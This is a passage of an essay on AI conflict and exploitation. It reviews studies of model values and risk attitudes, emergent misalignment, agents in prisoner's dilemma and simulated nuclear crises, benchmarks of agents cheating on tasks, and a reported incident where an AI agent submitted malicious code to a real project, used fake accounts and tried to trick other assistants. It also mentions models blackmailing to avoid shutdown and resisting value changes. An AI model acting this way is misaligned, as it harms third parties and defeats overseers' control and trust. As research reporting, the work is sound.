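In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, Mann (2023) studies wars across many centuries and concludes that a handful of rulers and advisers almost always made the decision to go to war, and that they rarely calculated carefully. This is a reason to doubt that the break-even probability describes how people decide. But Blattman's point about selection applies here too, since leaders who calculated well may have avoided many wars, and a study of wars leaves those cases out.

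If so few people decide, their attitudes to risk could matter a lot. In *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) calculated a risk score for more than 2,500 national leaders from their life histories. Leaders were more likely to use force if they had taken part in a rebellion, or had served in the military without seeing combat. Most rebellions fail, so a rebel who reaches power has already won a large gamble. The score made much more difference in autocracies, where fewer people can restrain a reckless leader.

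Studies like this can be circular if researchers judge a leader to be aggressive partly because of the wars that leader fought. In *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, Carter and Smith (2020) warn that some existing measures have this problem. They built a new measure from leaders' backgrounds, politics and psychological traits, covering 1875 to 2004. On this measure, replacing the most dovish leader with the most hawkish roughly doubles the probability that a country starts a conflict, from about 3% to about 6%, so even countries with the most hawkish leaders usually don't start one. Countries may also choose hawks when they already expect conflict, which would make hawks look more dangerous than they are.

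Leaders may also want war because they personally gain from it. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political bias and war*, analyse leaders whose ratio of risk to reward differs from their country's. Suppose the winner of a war takes 30 units from the loser, fighting costs each side 10, and the odds are even. Each country expects to lose 10 units on average. But a leader who gets all the country's gains and bears only a fifth of its losses counts victory as a gain of 20 and defeat as a loss of 8, so the leader expects to gain 6 on average from war. If the other country's leader weighs gains and losses equally, that country could prevent the war by paying between 6 and 10 units. If both leaders are biased in this way, no payment can satisfy them both.

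This theoretical result doesn't establish how many wars began for this reason, but it does show that the people or AIs making a decision can want a war that is bad for each side as a whole. An AI negotiating for a company might be in this position if its training rewarded it for successful deals while the company bore the losses from failed ones.

### When the weaker side cannot fight back

War was not ruinous for the people who conquered the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Around 1,700 Moriori lived there in 1835, under an old law that forbade killing. About 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived that year with guns and recent experience of war. Some of the younger Moriori men wanted to fight, but the Moriori held a meeting and decided to keep to the law, and by most accounts chose to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands.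 The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after years of disease and harsh treatment, only 101 Moriori were left.

The bargaining range explains why an offer to share could fail. If an attacker has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 1% of the prize, fighting is worth 98% of the prize to the attacker, so an offer of half won't prevent the attack. The Moriori could have avoided a war only by giving up nearly everything, which is in effect what happened to them.

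Thompson's model suggests that a patient ruler would keep its workers healthy, but the Moriori population fell by about 94% in 27 years even though their labour was valuable. The Moriori and their Māori conquerors shared Polynesian ancestors and wanted the same land, as Spolaore and Wacziarg would expect of related peoples. They differed most in their attitude to killing. An AI could similarly resemble its rivals in almost every way but lack the one moral restraint that would have protected them.

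We can't tell from a single conquest how often strong groups exploit weak ones, and histories of empire may make exploitation seem more common than it is. Blattman points out that Britain and France left their African colonies quickly and mostly peacefully once it was clear that the colonies might fight for independence. These cases suggest that the weaker side's ability to resist can matter more than how willing the stronger side is to exploit people.

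### How evolution can favour hostility

Some animals harm others even when they lose something by it. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour this kind of spite. Selection depends on how well an animal does compared with its competitors. Suppose five animals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, and one gives up 1 unit of fitness to take 5 from another. The average falls by 6/5, or 1.2 units, so the attacker gains 0.2 relative to the average. Among 101 animals, the average would fall by only about 0.06, so the attacker would end up well behind it. In a population of N, selection favours the attack only if the victim loses more than N − 1 times what the attacker gives up.

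Spite can also spread in larger populations if attackers can choose victims that are unlikely to carry their genes. Some bacteria burst to release a toxin that kills other strains nearby but spares close relatives, which carry a gene for immunity. Training that rewards AIs for outscoring one another could favour spite for a similar reason. Hamilton's argument suggests that the danger is greatest when only a few AIs compete.

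Hostility to outsiders may have a different origin. In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups like those of early humans. Each person was either selfish or altruistic, meaning willing to give something up to help the group. Each was also either tolerant of outsiders or parochial, meaning hostile to them. Tolerant people gained from trade with other groups. People who were both altruistic and parochial did the fighting, and groups with more of them tended to win wars and replace the losers.

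Under the conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor parochialism could have evolved alone. Altruists lost out by helping others, and parochial people missed the gains from trade. But the two traits could evolve together, because people who had both helped their groups win wars. The simulated populations tended to settle into either frequent war, with many parochial altruists, or peaceful trade among people who were tolerant and selfish.

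The simulation shows only that this could have happened. Its result depends on how often early humans fought, which archaeologists still dispute. But the simulation complicates Millidge's hope that competition among AIs would lead to friendship and cooperation, since both might come with hostility to outsiders. Thousands of copies of one AI would have an obvious group to be loyal to. They might also learn this kind of loyalty from human writing, even if groups of AIs never fought wars.

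### Peace between species

The animal record also gives some reason for hope, because most species that meet don't try to destroy each other, even when one is far more powerful. Some help each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys. Humans could wipe out many bees but have good reason to protect them as pollinators. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do, and humans rarely think about most kinds of plankton. If AGIs treated us in any of these ways, we might survive even if they didn't care about us.

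People who find this convincing can add that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with others or avoid them, as well as to destroy them. Humans might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if we could talk to them, and an AGI would be able to talk to us. So we shouldn't assume that a more capable species is more likely to destroy a weaker one.

But conquest can become easier without restraint becoming equally easier. Guns made the Chatham Islands much easier to conquer, but leaving them alone still meant giving up the land. Indifference can also be deadly. Humans have destroyed many rainforest species without wishing to harm them, by clearing the places where they lived.

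The species we see today are also a biased sample, because they exclude those that humans wiped out. Blattman explains this kind of bias with a story from the Second World War. American planes came back with bullet holes in their wings and bodies, and the military wanted to add armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended protecting the engines and cockpits instead, since planes hit in those places hadn't come back. Living species are like the planes that returned, so looking only at them leaves out cases such as Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow relative of the manatee. European explorers first encountered it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known animals by about 1768.

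Counting all pairs of species also gives too much weight to creatures such as plankton, which rarely have anything we want. Humans and AGIs would be in a different position if both wanted the same land and electricity. A fairer comparison would be with animals that lived on land humans wanted to farm, or whose meat was easy to take. Many of them did badly unless they were useful alive, were hard to catch, or had people who cared about them.

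## What measurements show about the values of current models

Large language models are much easier to study than the humans and animals in the historical record, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail each time, and the model won't remember its earlier answers.

### Inferring values from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two briefly described states of the world they would prefer. The descriptions came from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, since models often favour an option because of its position.

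A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers represented the value of each outcome as a bell curve rather than a single number. An outcome x has an average value μx and a spread σx, and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages are equal, the model should choose x half the time. If x's average is higher by 1 and the two squared spreads add up to 1, it should choose x about 84% of the time. Software finds the averages and spreads that best fit the choices, and the researchers then check how well these numbers predict choices the software hasn't seen.

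The predictions were better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. For the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. Larger models also gave a gamble a value closer to the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires, so it makes some sense to ask what break-even probability such a model would have. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

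Some of the inferred values were unpleasant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later. They were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is mildly reassuring about whether AIs would exploit others.

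These are odd weights on things humans care about. But the test could hardly have found a value that no human shares, because a model could only rank outcomes the researchers had thought to list.

### How much the answers depend on the question

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A if A gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "value ladders", each a series of seven statements in which one desirable or undesirable feature changes step by step. A ladder about a medical discovery might run from relieving mild symptoms to curing the disease. They had the model choose between each statement on a ladder and 30 fixed statements, then checked whether it chose each ladder statement at least as often as the one a step below.

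GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases when it answered immediately and in 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply rise with model size. The test is strict, since a drop of two percentage points at a single step counts as a failure. The results show that the models' preferences are less coherent than *Utility Engineering* suggested, but they could still be far from random.

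Context also affects models' choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, made either with no context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

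In another part of the study, the models ranked 15 countries on qualities such as culture and life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different rankings in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15. A model may be adapting to its readers without valuing anything differently, as a person would when writing for a newspaper rather than Reddit. But the effect is similar for someone trying to predict what an AI agent will do, because an agent always works in some context.

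These rankings may not motivate models at all. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, inferred rankings for seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of unseen choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

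The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. The sponsor did make some difference. Work for a plainly harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against work with no outcome attached, though training against harmful requests might explain that. If values are what an agent acts to bring about, a ranking that has no effect on its effort may not describe its values.

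### Risk, delay and other agents' losses

Researchers have also directly measured models' attitudes to risk, delay and other agents' losses, mostly through small hypothetical choices. These attitudes help determine an AI's break-even probability.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments. They assumed that a model values an investment at

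V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30. On these estimates, Qwen would prefer the riskier one and Ministral the safer one.

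We can also use the formula to calculate how likely a win must be for a gamble to be as good as no change. For a gamble that either gains or loses 20%, the probability is 53% for Qwen and 61% for Ministral. It would be 50% for an agent that valued every dollar equally.

These figures can't reliably be extended to stakes as large as the seizure of a data centre. Taken literally, the formula implies that Ministral would prefer a certain gain of 44% to a certain gain of 60%, so it can't hold for very large stakes. By contrast, *Risk-Averse AIs* warned that an AI that looks almost indifferent to risk in small gambles might be very cautious in large ones. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. When the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, and adding an obviously worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one of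 the original two.

Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. If this training works for large gambles too, developers may be able to choose how cautious an AI is.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how models value delayed rewards, using a standard questionnaire that offers some money now or more later. The answers give a discount rate k, where an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. The rate was 0.0016 for the Claude and Gemini models tested and 0.013 for ordinary people in earlier research. At these rates, $100 in a year would be worth about $63 today to the models and $17 to the people.

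Other evidence makes it doubtful that this apparent patience is stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's valuation of future money followed a smooth curve like the human one, but they excluded models whose answers were inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't trade money against delay consistently. The models may largely be repeating sensible financial advice they learned from text. Real patience would give an AI a reason not to ruin people it depends on, but it would also make lasting control more attractive.

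The evidence about other agents' losses is less comforting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three open models. In 15 tests where a model chose directly between outcomes, such as ways of dividing money, each model gave another player's payoff about as much weight as its own. In three games where the result also depended on what the other player did, the weight on the other player's payoff fell almost to zero. The models knew the rule the other player would follow, so uncertainty about its behaviour doesn't easily explain the change.

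A change like this could decide whether an AI attacks. In the earlier regional example, an AI that gives no weight to its rival's holding should attack if its chance of winning is above 22%, while an AI that weighs both holdings equally should never attack, because fighting only shrinks the total.

Abels and colleagues found no sign of spite, but their formula couldn't measure it directly because it didn't allow a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Spite could have appeared only as a preference for unequal payoffs, and the models were close to indifferent about inequality.

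In the games, the models put an average of 5% of the weight on the other player's payoff when Abels and colleagues told them to care only about themselves, and 93% when told to care only about the other player. The models also almost perfectly followed instructions to seek inequality. An AI agent's attitude to a rival may therefore depend heavily on who writes its instructions.

Some models may be easier to exploit than people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma, a Google model, would accept almost any positive offer when someone else proposed how to divide a sum of money. Its choices showed more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, whereas people usually show the opposite. An AI like this might rarely exploit others, but it would give a more aggressive AI a strong incentive to make harsh demands.

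### How alike the models are

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude and listed 3,307 values that Claude expressed. Most are values that many people would approve of, such as diplomatic cooperation. These conversations are better evidence about everyday behaviour than forced-choice questions, but people mostly ask Claude for help with human problems, so it has few occasions to express unfamiliar values.

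In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this list to look for disagreements between models. They generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph with no caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and another AI model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured each value.

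Researchers gave the models requests designed to provoke disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of them diverged substantially in more than 70,000. These counts don't show how often models would disagree in ordinary use. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. On some values, such as business effectiveness, the models didn't divide by developer, and one might express the value 4.5 times as often as another. The disagreements were about how to rank familiar values.

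The models look more alike when they judge which outcomes are better. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more similar to one another, probably because their training data overlap. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. All of them favoured exploration and growth most often, and benevolence and connection least often.

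Their writing is similar too, though researchers disagree about how similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 other models. They found the river in 80.5% of the answers and weaving in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

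Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised how the original study measured similarity. The study counted two answers as convergent if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similar meaning, but 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed that threshold. Pairs from the original study passed two to three times as often, so some similarity still needs explaining.

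Simpler measurements avoid this problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers to questions with many good answers. On one question, 95% of the answers were "oak". Among the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families have become more conformist with successive releases, while Claude's fifth generation has reversed the trend.

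*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and people picked out in 120 web documents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.259, almost as high as the 0.272 between two runs of GPT-5.4. Human readers scored only about 0.04 with one another. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178.

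These results are evidence against the idea that AIs from different developers would have independent sets of values. But a shared preference for oaks is only weak evidence about how two models would divide a data centre between them.

### How far training moves values

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that some models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond a narrow training task emergent misalignment.

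Later studies differ on how common it is and whether it is worse in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with greater severity in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship with model size. With so few models, one or two large ones could account for the difference.

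The same study found that deception rose more consistently than other bad behaviour, which is worrying because deception is one of the main ways to exploit someone without a fight. But deception is also a familiar human vice, so emergent misalignment is evidence that training can easily make a model worse, but weaker evidence that training can give a model values unlike any human's.

This misalignment may also be fairly easy to prevent. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented misalignment and kept over 90% of the improvement in performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples could realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed those differences,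 they could make the models misaligned, realign them, and make them misaligned again.

Developers would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a test made of fictional dilemmas, in which models from several developers had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models on very similar dilemmas improved their scores on the test but not in separate audits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* notes that this training also makes the test less useful, because a model can pass it without having become safer.

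Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its misbehaviour on the test to almost zero. This is encouraging because giving advice is quite different from facing a threat of shutdown. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

Results at other stages of training are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its reasoning training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect mostly disappeared after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that teaching a model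 the content of its behavioural guidelines helps later alignment training carry over to new situations.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So even if training makes a model considerate towards the people it talks to, the model may not be considerate towards a rival company's AI when negotiating with it for a user.

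### Later, more autonomous systems

A chatbot answering a question about hypothetical money has nothing to win or lose, but an AI that had controlled its own machines for a year would have something to protect, and perhaps an unfinished project that needed more machines. Current models may have no settled attitude to such gains and losses. Developers might also train an AI that controls its own machines mainly by rewarding results on long tasks, which could give it values that the same company's earlier chatbots lacked.

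A more strategic AI would also have reasons to misrepresent its values. It could claim to be cautious and generous so that humans would leave it running, or claim not to mind conflict to get a better deal from a rival. Consistent answers wouldn't rule this out, because a capable AI could lie consistently.

Examining a model's internal activity may help show what it values. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from this activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. But they trained their predictor on the model's own answers, so if those answers were false, the predictor might have learned only to predict what the model would say.

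## How AI agents behave when taking advantage of others pays

An AI can lie about its values, but its behavior may still reveal them. Researchers can put a model in a situation where it would gain by betraying or deceiving someone, then watch what it does. The most useful experiments also vary the gain, or the chance that the victim will retaliate. Otherwise we can't tell whether a model behaves well because the gain isn't worth the risk or would behave well regardless.

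### Repeated dilemmas

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had small language models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner and varied the chance of retaliation. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 points and the other gets none.

Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. A betrayed partner can retaliate only if there is another round, so betrayal is riskier when matches tend to last longer. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and then betrays in every later round. If the chance of ending is *e*, the match lasts 1/*e* rounds on average. A player that always cooperates gets 3 points a round, or 3/*e* on average. A player that always betrays gets 5 points in the first round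 and 1 in each later round, or 5 + (1 − *e*)/*e* on average. These totals are equal when *e* is 50%, so a player that cares only about points should cooperate with this partner when the chance of ending is lower than that and betray when it is higher.

The table compares these expected totals with how often OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated against all their opponents. (The totals ignore a limit of 30 rounds per match.)

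| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always betraying | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Each of these tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of the two models and of ten simple programs. There were five phases. In each phase, every player played every other, for a total of 276 matches, and the strategies that scored best got more copies in the next phase. Over seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions.

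Gemini's choices roughly matched the calculation. It mostly cooperated when its partners would probably have time to retaliate, and almost never when they wouldn't. By the end of the 75% tournament, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, and the other eight used a strategy that opens with a betrayal. GPT-4o-mini had died out by the third phase.

Tests with only long matches would have made Gemini look almost as trustworthy as GPT-4o-mini. Gemini seems to have cooperated mainly because other players might retaliate, since it almost stopped cooperating when they could not. This fits the finding by Abels and colleagues that models gave almost no weight to other players' payoffs in strategic games.

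GPT-4o-mini may have kept cooperating because it was generous, or because it failed to work out that betrayal scores better in a short match. Payne and Alloui-Cros think it failed to adapt, which is plausible because every model was told to maximise its own score. If they are right, a more capable model with the same instructions might betray its partners, and GPT-4o-mini's cooperation would be weak evidence of how its successors would behave.

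In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, joined the other two. Their only other opponents were a program that tried to work out its opponent's strategy and one that chose at random. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and all three models cooperated in more than 92% of rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that even Gemini recognised that cooperation was worthwhile among opponents able to reciprocate. But the high rate doesn't show that Gemini was more considerate towards other AIs, because a player that answers betrayal with betrayal will also cooperate more when the players around it rarely betray anyone.

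Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The prisoner's dilemma is also widely discussed, so the models had surely read about it, though probably not about how to play it against one another.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a game with many more choices than the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves and a well-known theory. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Their actions didn't have to match their announcements.

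Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to go back to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to learn escalation than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations.

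The game itself may be a simpler explanation. Every contest ended with one winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to compromise. Two real governments that split disputed territory evenly both do better than two that destroy each other, but a game that records only who won leaves out most of the deals that both sides would prefer to war.

The most interesting result for the trade-off between exploitation and conflict is that GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. Nine games had no explicit deadline and twelve had a time limit, though six of those twelve ended in a knockout well before it. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 175 is nuclear posturing and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

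This is how an agent would behave if it wanted to win and cared about little else. A side that is behind when time runs out loses, so holding back is no better for it than attacking and failing. Its break-even probability is therefore zero, as it was for the AI whose project was worthless with fewer than 75 units of computing. Without a deadline, a side that is behind might still recover, so it has something to lose by attacking. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next week would also face a deadline.

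The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, because Payne built them into particular scenarios. A story about a collapsing regime might encourage desperate moves even without a time limit. Each group also had very few games.

The models were often deceptive. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which helped it build trust. Once the crisis became nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than those it had announced. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns in one game and then chose a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, citing its record of not following through on its threats.

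Peaceful behavior at low stakes was therefore a poor guide to behavior at high stakes. This casts doubt on the hope, discussed earlier alongside Millidge's talk, that AIs with long memories could rely on one another's reputations. An agent that expects one very valuable chance to cheat has a reason to behave well until then.

Payne also found that threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down, and that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. The models in these games could announce their intentions but couldn't bind themselves to a settlement. Some researchers hope that AIs will avoid war by proving what they intend, but that might well make matters worse if AIs can make credible threats without being able to make credible promises.

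It would help to know how people behave in similar games. Payne describes an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behavior also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the crisis, so their aggression may have been partly due to the wording.

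### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A model in a war game is supposed to compete. Most AI agents have more harmless jobs, but they might still take advantage of someone to get the job done. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It lists scores for 20 models, each the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

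Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This was exploitation on a very small scale, since the agent completed its task by harming the other team.

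OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, almost eight times less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates vary too widely for a single cheating rate for AI in general to be of much use. Something about how developers build particular models must matter a great deal.

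Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, would cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks if it cheated as often in everyday use. But the everyday rate could be quite different, because Gray Swan wrote these scenarios to measure cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, also measures cheating, in tests of whether models can find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a computer system. It counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules ban it or it goes outside the task's limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time. They often said the rules allowed it, and some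 may have misunderstood the rules.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems reasonable if a model cheats because it doesn't care about rules or the people they protect. It is less clear that the model would risk a serious conflict, because it has nothing to lose in these tests, and even a very cautious AI might commit petty theft, as in the earlier $10 example.

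A low rate of cheating may be more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't cheat even when it would face no penalty must have some other reason to hold back. The reason could be concern for others or respect for instructions, but it could also be a suspicion that it is being watched.

### The attack on a software project

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended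 limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

In the worst of these, the agent submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It also created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, we could learn little from the case about how it treats real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run in a simulated environment. They started from the model's summary of its work and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection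 was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 steps or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

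Explicitly forbidding Mythos 5 to attack had a large effect, so it wasn't simply ignoring what it read. But the researchers detected no effect from information about the victim, so the model seems to have hardly responded to the fact that somebody would suffer.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

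They also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed several times at a hacking task and could get further by attacking an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
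| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it had met or expected obstacles, like an agent whose chance of success is below its break-even probability. Opus 5.5 reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, which is more like the absolute prohibition discussed earlier. If attacking became easier, we should expect GPT-5.5's rate to rise before Opus 5.5's.

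Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. A more capable model finds fewer obstacles. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the rise among OpenAI's models, based on tests AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release.

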